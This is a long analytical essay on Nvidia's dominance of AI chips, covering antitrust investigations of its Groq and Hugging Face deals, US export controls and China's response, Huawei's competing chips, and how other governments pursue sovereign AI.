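The US Justice Department began investigating Nvidia under President Biden. The inquiry covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and whether it pressured buyers, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Kirkwood says officials asked in 2024 whether Nvidia penalised customers who also used other companies' chips, and whether those who bought only from Nvidia got better prices and supply. She also cites a report that the department had subpoenaed Nvidia, which Nvidia denied at the time.

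Nvidia acknowledged that it gave priority to customers likely to put its chips to use quickly. That can be a sensible policy in a shortage, but it could also hide favouritism. Investigators could compare customers whose data centres were equally ready. If those who had also bought AMD chips regularly waited longer, this would suggest that Nvidia was punishing them.

In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a designer of chips for running trained AI models, and hired its founder and other executives. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal to…*, reports that the department has asked Nvidia for information about the deal. Companies must report large mergers to the government in advance. Under American rules, an exclusive licence counts as a purchase, but Nvidia's licence was not exclusive,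 so Groq could in principle license the same technology to others. However, authorities must disregard a deal's structure if the companies chose it to avoid review. The Justice Department would therefore need to show that Nvidia structured the deal to avoid review and that the deal worked like a merger.

Stanciuc reports that the department could seek fines but is unlikely to undo the deal. The penalty for failing to report a merger was about $53,000 a day in 2025, or $19 million for a full year. Nvidia now earns that much profit in about 40 minutes, so the penalty would hardly deter it from a similar deal.

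Groq was an unusual competitor because its early chips kept data on the processor itself and needed no high-bandwidth memory. It could therefore have added computing power even while that memory was sold out. Nvidia can afford to produce far more of these chips than Groq could, but it has less reason to sell them cheaply because they might replace its own GPUs.

In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, which runs the main website where developers share open AI models and data, for $12.9 billion. Stan reports that officials are asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use the site to harm rivals. Hugging Face also maintains popular software that runs on several companies' chips. AI agents are making it easier for developers to leave CUDA, but leaving would become harder again if Nvidia neglected the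 versions of this software for AMD's chips or Google's TPUs. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open.

### Nvidia's defence

Nvidia has generally responded to these investigations by saying that its test results show it wins on merit, and that customers can choose whatever product suits them best. A spokesperson told the New York Times that the Groq deal was an example of "the American system working as designed". Stanciuc notes that the spokesperson defended the deal's outcome but didn't explain its structure.

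Nvidia's early investment in CUDA and its fast chip links support the claim that it became dominant on merit, which is legal in the United States. But a company with a better product can still break the law, so test results can't show whether Nvidia delayed deliveries to customers who also bought from its rivals.

The largest buyers already use many chips other than Nvidia's, but many smaller companies have had no practical alternative. An antitrust authority would find it easier to show that Nvidia is dominant among these smaller companies than across the whole market, but these companies buy only a small part of the world's compute.

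### Whether remedies would add compute or lower prices

Most AI chips are in the United States, so an American order would directly cover most of Nvidia's customers, while a French or European order would directly cover only a small part of its business. Nvidia might still apply the changes required by a French or European order worldwide to keep its terms simple.

A ban on tying would let customers buy Nvidia's chips without its networking equipment, but it might not save them any money. Suppose a buyer will pay at most $40,000 for a chip and its share of the network, and a competitor offers equally good network equipment for $3,000. If Nvidia has to sell the chip separately, it can charge $37,000 for it, and the buyer still pays $40,000 in total. Customers would benefit later, if the ban kept independent network suppliers in business. AMD depends on one of them, Broadcom, for the switches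 in its new racks.

Opening up Nvidia's software could lower prices more. In 2004, the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give competitors the information needed to make their server software work with Windows. A similar order could require Nvidia to document CUDA fully and drop licence terms that restrict translating CUDA programs for other chips. If this forced Nvidia to match AMD's price per unit of compute, B200 prices would fall by 26%. With chips at half of a data centre's cost, the same budget would then buy 15% more compute, or about six weeks' growth, if factories could make the extra chips. AI agents may bring much of this benefit without an order.

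Rules for fair allocation would protect customers from losing their place in the queue when they buy from Nvidia's rivals. They would not create more chips, and a badly designed rule could waste some. If Nvidia had to fill orders strictly by date, some chips would go to data centres that had no power yet. A chip that becomes outdated after four years loses about 6% of its useful life if it waits three months for power. A better rule would let Nvidia consider whether a data centre is ready but not which other chips the customer buys.

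Blocking a merger preserves a possible competitor but doesn't lower current prices. It is easier than regulating Nvidia's conduct because the authority doesn't have to supervise the company's sales for years. Stopping the Arm deal kept Arm's designs available to other chip companies on terms Nvidia doesn't set. Groq's executives have already moved to Nvidia, so even cancelling the licence might not restore Groq as the competitor it was.

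### Competition, bargaining or retaliation?

In the French opinion and the American questions, regulators raise similar worries about discrimination between customers and dependence on Nvidia's products. This overlap suggests that the concern about competition is genuine, because the Justice Department has no reason to weaken an American company for France's benefit. France also wants its own AI industry, which cheaper chips would help.

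China's case looks more like bargaining or retaliation. China opened it a week after the United States tightened its chip export controls, and announced the preliminary finding during trade talks in Madrid. In July 2025, China suspended an antitrust investigation of the American chemical company DuPont shortly before another round of talks. Still, Nvidia accepted the Mellanox conditions in 2020, and bundling and compatibility are ordinary concerns in competition law. Leaving the case unresolved lets China keep pressure on Nvidia without cutting itself off from the company's chips.

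American trade threats could discourage other governments from acting against Nvidia. In August 2025, President Trump threatened countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies with tariffs and limits on chip exports. The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion the next month anyway, and Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. Dependence on Nvidia gives governments a reason to act against it, but also makes doing so riskier. A threat to withhold chips would probably be more effective than it was in the Google case, because a country bringing a case against Nvidia may need the company's chips for its own data centres.

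Kirkwood expects governments that rely on Nvidia for their AI plans to be tempted to drop their investigations. The American government has a similar conflict of interest. When reporters asked about the Hugging Face deal, the Justice Department declined to comment but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. In July 2026, however, the French investigation was still moving towards a decision. It has taken more than three years, but that is not a sign of political pressure, since the European Commission took longer to investigate Intel. If France does close the case, it may be because investigators found too little evidence.

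## American export controls and China's response

The American government has barred China from buying Nvidia's best chips since October 2022. China has responded by supporting its own chip designers, restricting exports of metals that other countries need and, since 2025, rejecting many of the Nvidia chips that the American government was willing to let it buy.

### How one company's dominance gives a government leverage

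In Hirschman's account, a government can gain power over another country by threatening to stop trade with it. The threat is strongest when the other country gains a lot from the trade and can't easily replace it, while the country making the threat can easily trade elsewhere. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's, so Bulgaria had far more to lose if trade stopped.

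Trade in AI chips has also become lopsided. China provided $17 billion of Nvidia's revenue, or 13%, in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed sales of data-centre chips there at $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. That was 2% of the company's revenue. As long as other customers want more chips than Nvidia can supply, it loses little by not selling to China.

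In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman applied a similar idea to networks and called it "weaponized interdependence". When much of the world's business passes through a few companies, the government with legal power over them can cut off its adversaries, which Akimitsu summarises as the chokepoint effect. The government can also make the companies hand over information about their customers, which is the panopticon effect. Governments have used SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, in both ways. After 2001 the US Treasury searched its records to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions that the US government had pressed for.

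*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips are easier for governments to control than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. Governments can count chips, and large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. Only a few companies design and make the chips, so governments have few to supervise. The paper covers AI safety in general as well as rivalry between states, and its proposals include an international chip registry and reports from cloud companies on large training runs. It also warns that controls could concentrate power and encourage countries to build separate supply chains.

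Washington would have leverage even if Nvidia weren't dominant, because American companies designed 97% of the AI computing power sold. The AI chip market's HHI, a measure of concentration, was about 4,800 by company in late 2025, but would be about 9,400 (97² + 3²) by the designer's country. American rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Having one dominant supplier mainly makes chips easier to track, since most of the sales records are in one place.

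Using this leverage gives other countries a reason to escape it. Suppose a government thinks there is a chance q each year that it will lose access to American chips, at a cost of L. A domestic chip industry would cost F a year and avoid a share e of the loss. It is worth paying for if

q × e × L > F

If losing access to foreign chips would cost a country $50 billion, and a domestic chip industry costing $10 billion a year would avoid half of that loss, the government should build the industry once the chance of a cut-off exceeds 40%. A country that has never been refused chips may put the chance well below that, but China could not do so after the United States restricted chip exports to it in October 2022.

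### The American rules from 2022 to 2026

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the United States began trying to restrict China's access to advanced semiconductors in 2018. Rules aimed at AI chips followed in 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export rules, has revised the AI chip rules repeatedly.

| Date | American decision | Result |
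|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence required for chips that combine high speed with fast links | Nvidia can't sell the A100 or H100 and designs versions with slower links |
| October 2023 | Licence depends on speed, whatever the links | Nvidia can't sell those versions and designs the H20 |
| December 2024 | Restrictions on high-bandwidth memory | Chinese designers lose their main source of new memory |
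| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Sales stop |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales may resume in return for 15% of the revenue | Few sales |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200, with a 25% tariff | No sales by late February, $2.4 billion in the quarter to October |
| November 2026 | Licence required for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |

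Nvidia twice designed a chip to fit just under the US export limit. One of these chips, the H20, has about 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed but reads memory about 20% faster. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained model, so the H20 was much more useful for running models than its 8-bit speed suggested.

The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. The arrangement was worth little, because Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

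On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 if the government received 25%, according to JD Supra. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* put this into effect in January 2026, replacing a presumption that licences would be refused with case-by-case review. The rule covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 and H200 both score about 15,800. The B200, at about 40,000, still cannot be sold to China.

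A seller must show that the United States has enough of the chips for itself. BIS also requires the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers and an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and PYMNTS reports caps on volume. Because of the laboratory test, the chips must enter the United States before going to China, and Gibson Dunn's *The Trump Administration's New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026) explains that they incur a 25% import tariff when they do. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government taxes the chips as imports. Sellers can't easily avoid the tariff by shipping from other countries, because BIS still presumes that it will refuse those shipments, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

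Nvidia's high margin makes a payment this large possible. The payment on a $30,000 chip would be $7,500, more than twice what Raymond James estimates an H100 costs to make. The government in effect takes a share of the profit Nvidia earns from its market power and the chip shortage.

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. The November 2026 rule is meant to prevent this (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide computing power above a set limit to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. In three months, that many chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ training operations, roughly a fortieth of the 10²⁶ mentioned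 earlier for leading models. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The same rule formally ended a 2025 plan for licensing chip sales worldwide, which the Trump administration had never enforced.

### Checking where chips are

An export licence has little effect if the chips later go somewhere else. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He explained that Nvidia sells to computer makers, which supply cloud companies and data centres, so Nvidia often doesn't know who the final user is (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

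AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) lists two bills in Congress with support from both parties. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad, and the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip sales to China, much as it can block arms sales.

One way to check a location is to have a trusted server send the chip a question that only this chip can answer, because it holds a secret key. The server then measures the time t until the reply arrives. If signals travel at speed v, the chip is no further away than

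v × t / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. This check can confirm that a chip is in roughly the right region without revealing what it is computing. But a slow reply may only mean that the network is busy, and the check does not identify who is renting the chip remotely.

Nvidia has developed its own system, Fleet Intelligence, to help identify and locate chips beyond its immediate customers. Huang told senators that not every customer or country would accept it. Location checks would strengthen what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect and give foreign buyers who fear surveillance another reason to buy from other suppliers.

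### China turns Nvidia's chips away

China made this objection in July 2025, soon after Washington allowed the H20 again. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained "backdoors" (hidden functions for tracking it or switching it off), and cited American proposals for location checks. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. The regulator then discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, and in November, according to Reuters, officials told data centres built with state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

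The offer of a better chip, the H200, made little difference at first. In December 2025, days after Trump's announcement, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that China was rejecting it (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). Nvidia had sold none there by late February (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In July, an American official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

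China let some H200 chips in the following month. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. Washington had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. By keeping most of them abroad, China could give its AI companies more computing power without taking many customers from Chinese chipmakers. The American rule on foreign data centres now makes that compromise much harder.

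The $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October would equal 80,000 to 96,000 H200s at $25,000 to $30,000 a chip. Bloomberg reports that Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s and left them out of its forecasts.

### Gallium and rare earths

China has chokepoints of its own, including gallium and the processing of rare earths, which are metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. In Akimitsu's data, rare earth processing has an HHI of 8,100, the same as advanced packaging, and gallium is close to the maximum of 10,000. Because such materials are a tiny part of a product's cost, Akimitsu sees the danger in losing them altogether, not in higher prices.

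In 2023 China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It banned sales of both to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington restricted exports of memory chips to China. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and some car factories abroad stopped production for lack of magnets made with them.

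China's most ambitious measure came in October 2025, when it said it would require licences even for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, and would review applications related to advanced chips case by case. American chip export rules apply to foreign factories in a similar way. Trump threatened a further 100% tariff, but the two governments agreed a truce before the end of the month. China suspended the October rules and the ban on gallium sales, while Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. China's hold on these materials therefore won it a concession on export controls, which its antitrust case over Mellanox hasn't visibly done.

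Akimitsu finds that for every mineral with reported reserves, the reserves are less concentrated in a few countries than refining is. Other countries could therefore build their own refineries, and China also weakens its leverage by using it, because doing so gives them a reason to build.

### What Chinese chips can do

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it sold 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or only 2.9% of the world's sales. That is still more computing power than Nvidia sold to China under license in the quarter to October 2026. If Huawei's sales had not grown between those two quarters, it would still have accounted for about 60% of the two companies' combined total.

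Its chips are far behind Nvidia's in speed. The table sets the plan that Huawei announced in September 2025 beside two Nvidia chips.

| Chip | Release | 8-bit speed (H100 = 1) | Memory speed (per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2026 | 0.5 | 1.6–4 TB |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | Late 2027 (planned) | 1.0 | 9.6 TB |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | Late 2028 (planned) | 2.0 | 14.4 TB |
| Nvidia B200 | Late 2024 | 2.5 | 8 TB |
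| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | about 9 | 22 TB |

Even if Huawei keeps to this plan, its best chip at the end of 2028 will be slower at 8-bit arithmetic than one Nvidia introduced four years earlier. The gap in memory speed is smaller, so Huawei's chips should do better at running models than at training them.

Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a Huawei system of 384 chips had about 1.7 times the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack and used nearly four times as much power. It therefore needed about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation. China has been adding power stations quickly, so the extra power use matters less there than in countries where data centres wait years for a grid connection.

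Manufacturing is a harder problem. The most advanced factories print their finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell these machines to China, so China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has to expose the same layer several times with older ones, which takes longer and produces more defective chips. High-bandwidth memory may be just as scarce. Chinese designers built up stocks before the American restrictions of December 2024, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT is trying to catch up with the three foreign suppliers. Huawei says it has developed its own memory for the Ascend 950.

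The barriers may not hold indefinitely. Reuters reported in *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* that the chairmen of two House committees urged the government in February 2026 to tighten limits on chipmaking machines, while China seemed to be making the breakthroughs that Washington had tried to prevent.

### Do the controls slow China or speed up its independence?

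Huang argues that banning all chip sales would push China to expand its own industry and give Huawei an opening. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) notes that he and Nvidia have a financial interest in selling to a market he has valued at $50 billion. But Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* supports part of his case. It finds that the restrictions have accelerated Chinese investment and may have reduced American companies' sales, and therefore their research capacity.

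Restrictions on chips increase demand for Chinese alternatives, while restrictions on chipmaking machines limit their supply. A Chinese AI company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei or another Chinese designer, which gains revenue and users who find faults and write software for its chips. Without the best machines, however, the designers' manufacturers can't make enough chips to meet this demand. Huang's argument is therefore strongest against a ban on chips, while the case that controls slow China rests more on restricting machines and memory.

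There is good evidence that the controls have limited China's computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. His statement is more convincing than the same one from an American official, because he had no reason to make the policy look effective. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, which would need about 20 months to reach the current American level if its computing power grew 3.3-fold a year. The controls can't account for the whole gap, because American companies have also invested far more money.

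The evidence that controls sped up China's independence is less clear. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips an official goal the next year, long before it lost access to the H100. The main change after 2022 was in the behaviour of private companies, which had preferred Nvidia's chips while they could get them.

American officials have also underestimated Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI's figure for the last quarter alone is equivalent to 132,000 H100s, which implies well over 132,000 Huawei chips because each was slower than an H100. Some of these chips may have used processor dies that TSMC made for an intermediary before discovering that they were going to Huawei, so the figure doesn't prove that Chinese factories could have made that many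 on their own.

When Washington allowed sales of the H200 to China, China limited imports to protect its own suppliers. This doesn't support Huang's argument that selling to China would keep it dependent on American technology. It fits his claim that the controls had turned China away from Nvidia, but lifting them did not restore the old dependence.

Losing Chinese customers has not visibly reduced Nvidia's research. In its latest quarter, the company returned nearly 12 times as much to shareholders as it received from licensed sales to China. The loss could matter more once Nvidia has chips to spare.

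The controls have probably left China with less computing power for now, while giving its chip designers a larger protected market. Whether they end China's need for foreign chips sooner depends mostly on how quickly it can make better chipmaking machines and memory.

### Nvidia and the White House

In November 2026 Huang resigned after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a businesswoman with reported links to Chinese intelligence. He says he gave her no sensitive information and doesn't believe she is a spy. On 17 November Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the company did not intend to bring Huang back. Six days later the board voted unanimously to bring him back.

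Trump had publicly called for Huang's return, and Semafor reported that he telephoned a board meeting to argue for it (Mollman, *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*). Nvidia said in its announcement that senior government officials had given the board their views, and that it was therefore confident Huang's return posed no national security risk. When a reporter asked whether the fall in Nvidia's share price had influenced him, Trump said "probably so", though he considered the long term more important (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved': Trump says 'I convinced' Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang*). The shares rose more than 30% on the day of the announcement.

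Nvidia and the government therefore depend on each other. Nvidia needs licences, and the government's view of its chief executive helped decide who ran the company. But the president also had reason to worry about a company whose shares affect the whole stock market. If five chip designers of similar size had shared the market, a change of leadership at one of them would probably not have led to a call from the White House.

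This closeness may also have affected licensing. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. At the December hearing, Huang said he had donated $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, according to AP. Neither fact proves that Nvidia bought favourable treatment, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

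Senators from both parties wanted more control. The Senate Banking Committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", and Elizabeth Warren, its leading Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang put profit before national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary in case he refuses to testify. Nvidia has set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and is looking for a chief compliance officer.

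Foreign buyers could conclude from the episode that a contract with Nvidia offers limited protection against the American government, because the president can influence the company through its board as well as through export law. They could also conclude that a promise of access to chips is hard to rely on for the life of a data centre, because American policy can change quickly in either direction, as it did with the H20.

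### The effect on the world's compute

Export controls have changed who has the world's compute more than they have reduced the total. While factories are at full capacity, Nvidia can sell the chips that China doesn't receive to other buyers. But if the surplus of October 2026 lasted, losing Chinese customers would mean fewer orders, and factories would make fewer chips.

Some AI computing power did go to waste. Nvidia's stock of 700,000 unsold H200s equalled about 3.5% of the world's total, or the amount added in ten days. At the H100 contract rate of $2.35 an hour, three months in a warehouse meant about $3.6 billion in lost rental income.

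However, China's factories add capacity that doesn't depend on TSMC or the three large memory makers. If none of Huawei's output would otherwise have existed, its 2.9% share of sales would put the world total about nine days ahead of where it would have been. A 10% share would put it about a month ahead. The true gain is smaller, because China would have made some chips anyway. Limits on chipmaking machines also counteract the increase in Chinese output that limits on chips encourage.

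A separate Chinese industry also repeats work that Nvidia has already done. If designing a chip costs $3 billion, Nvidia can spread that over nearly 12 million H100-equivalents a year at its late-2025 rate, or about $250 each. At Huawei's rate of about 530,000 a year, the figure would be $5,700. Huawei also has to maintain its own alternative to CUDA, and Chinese developers have to adapt their programs to it. The same money and engineers could have produced more computing power in a single market if the two governments had trusted each other enough to share one.

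In the long run, competition from China could matter more than the capacity it adds now. In the earlier calculation, halving Nvidia's prices would be worth about three months' growth if factories could make the extra chips. AMD and Google can't add that manufacturing capacity because they use the same suppliers as Nvidia, but Chinese companies are building their own capacity. So far these companies sell mostly at home, and in May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate American export rules. They will put little pressure on Nvidia's prices outside China until they can make more chips than China needs and foreign buyers are willing to risk American penalties.

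## How other governments try to reduce their dependence

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a plan to limit how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. China had faced restrictions since 2022, but the new limits also applied to friendly countries, including several NATO members.

### The country ranking of January 2025 and its successors

The plan, called the AI Diffusion Rule, set different limits for different buyers. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the main terms:

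| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| 18 close allies, including Germany, Japan and South Korea | None |
| Most other countries | About 50,000 advanced GPUs per country, or 100,000 if the government signed an agreement with Washington |
| Companies from those countries that met American security standards | About 320,000 GPUs each over two years |
| Anyone placing a small order, outside countries of concern such as China | No licence needed for up to about 1,700 GPUs |

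OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of that year, so a cap of 50,000 would have limited a country to about 3% of OpenAI's computing power.

The plan exempted ten members of the European Union and restricted the other 17, including Poland, Austria and Portugal. According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), members of the parliament objected that this divided the EU's single market. In their *Joint Statement*, European commissioners Virkkunen and Šefčovič argued that the EU should be able to buy American chips "without limitations". Science Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears that the limits could derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers.

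The Trump administration dropped the plan on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the plan would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

Washington then negotiated with individual countries, starting with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In March 2026 officials drafted a rule requiring American permission for nearly all AI chip exports. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that the rule would give Washington broad control over whether other countries could build AI data centres. The government withdrew the draft about a week later, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft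 Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). EMSNow's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* reported that officials had also discussed using the Gulf deals, in which the buyers agreed to invest in the United States, as a formal model for other countries.

The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres formally cancelled the ranking but added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts companies with headquarters in the United States if the exporter reports the sales. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian company would need. This gives Malaysia a reason to rent from American companies even if it would rather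 own the chips. The bureau also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

Most EU countries, Japan, South Korea and India can currently buy Nvidia's chips without a licence, though they can't be sure this will last.

### Buying more chips now

Many governments describe their response as "sovereign AI". *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines this as the ability to govern important AI systems under national law while keeping enough control over data, compute, models and safety. The definition covers anything from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign suppliers, so a country can pursue sovereign AI while still using Nvidia's chips.

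Nvidia encourages governments to develop sovereign AI. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites the company's technical guide to building sovereign AI models and the Sovereign AI Summit at its 2025 conference. In August 2025, Nvidia expected its sovereign AI revenue to exceed $20 billion that financial year, more than double the previous year's.

South Korea made one of the largest purchases. In October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the country, with about 50,000 for the government's projects and the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver.

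India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. The mission subsidises Indian companies and researchers who rent GPUs from private data centres. Of the first 18,693 GPUs on offer, 14,376 were Nvidia H100s or H200s.

Japan's Fugaku, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2020, runs entirely on processors from the Japanese company Fujitsu. Its successor, planned for about 2030, will combine a Fujitsu processor with Nvidia GPUs, so in this case Japan is becoming more dependent on Nvidia.

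Britain's public programme is much smaller. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the government committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and that capacity rose from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS within a year. (An exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second.) The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, provides most of that capacity. It draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much.

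A twentyfold increase in the computing power of Britain's public programme over five years is about 1.8-fold a year. If the world's computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would grow about 390-fold in that time, and the programme's share of it would fall by 95%.

Buying Nvidia chips offers some protection against a future cut-off, because a country could keep running existing AI models on the chips it already had within its borders for several years after new deliveries stopped. But it would quickly fall behind. If its computing power had been growing 3.3-fold a year, it would have 30% of what it would otherwise have had after one year without deliveries, and 9% after two.

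### Pooling purchases

European countries already buy supercomputers together through a public body called EuroHPC. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for four or five "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. By June, 76 groups had expressed interest and together planned to buy at least 3 million chips, far more than the fund could pay for.

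Five gigafactories filled with Nvidia B200s would provide about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. At the price given earlier, the chips alone would cost $18.5 billion. If all five opened by the end of 2027, they would provide about 0.6% of the world's AI computing power at current growth rates, compared with 6% if they had opened at the end of 2025. Delay would therefore reduce Europe's share far more than Nvidia's margin does.

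Pooling could also make a European chip affordable. In the earlier calculation, a buyer recovered a $3 billion design cost after about 313,000 H100-equivalents. Few countries need that many, but the five gigafactories together would need four times that number. This would help only if they agreed on one design and accepted the risk that it might arrive late or perform badly. If each site chooses the best chip on sale, pooling may secure a discount from Nvidia without reducing Europe's dependence on it.

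### Designing chips at home

South Korea has gone further than most other US partners in designing its own AI chips. In 2022 the government announced a programme of about 826 billion won ($630 million) to develop AI chips and use them in Korean data centres by 2030. The start-up FuriosaAI turned down an $800 million takeover offer from Meta in early 2025, and the Korean electronics company LG later adopted FuriosaAI's RNGD chip to run trained AI models.

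An RNGD has about a quarter of an H100's 8-bit speed and draws about a quarter as much power, so it does roughly as much work per watt as an H100, though less than a B200. FuriosaAI received its first 4,000 mass-produced RNGDs in January 2026. These equal about 1,000 H100s, while 260,000 B200s would equal about 660,000 H100s. Even if it cost only $500 million to design, a chip with the savings assumed earlier would have to supply 52,000 H100-equivalents, or about 200,000 RNGDs, to break even.

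The EU is funding several AI chip designs. In 2025 EuroHPC awarded the Dutch start-up Axelera AI up to €61.6 million to develop Titania, a chip for running trained models. The award is a small fraction of what it would probably cost to develop a chip that rivals Nvidia's best.

Malaysia chose a cheaper approach in March 2025, agreeing to pay Arm $250 million over ten years for chip designs and training. The November 2026 rule could make it harder to have chips based on those designs manufactured. Factories must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has left fewer ways to do so when the designer is in a country that needs a licence to buy AI chips. A Malaysian company could therefore need American approval for a chip designed in Malaysia and made in Taiwan.

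Home-designed chips also depend on the same few suppliers as Nvidia's. TSMC makes the RNGD, which uses memory from SK Hynix. That memory is domestic for South Korea, but most other countries would have to import it too.

### Making chips at home

The EU's Chips Act, which took effect in September 2023, aimed to raise €43 billion of public and private investment and to double Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission expected only 11.7%. Intel cancelled the most ambitious project, a factory in Magdeburg, Germany, that would have received nearly €10 billion in subsidies. TSMC and three European partners are building a factory in Dresden, but it will make older types of chip, mainly for cars and industry.

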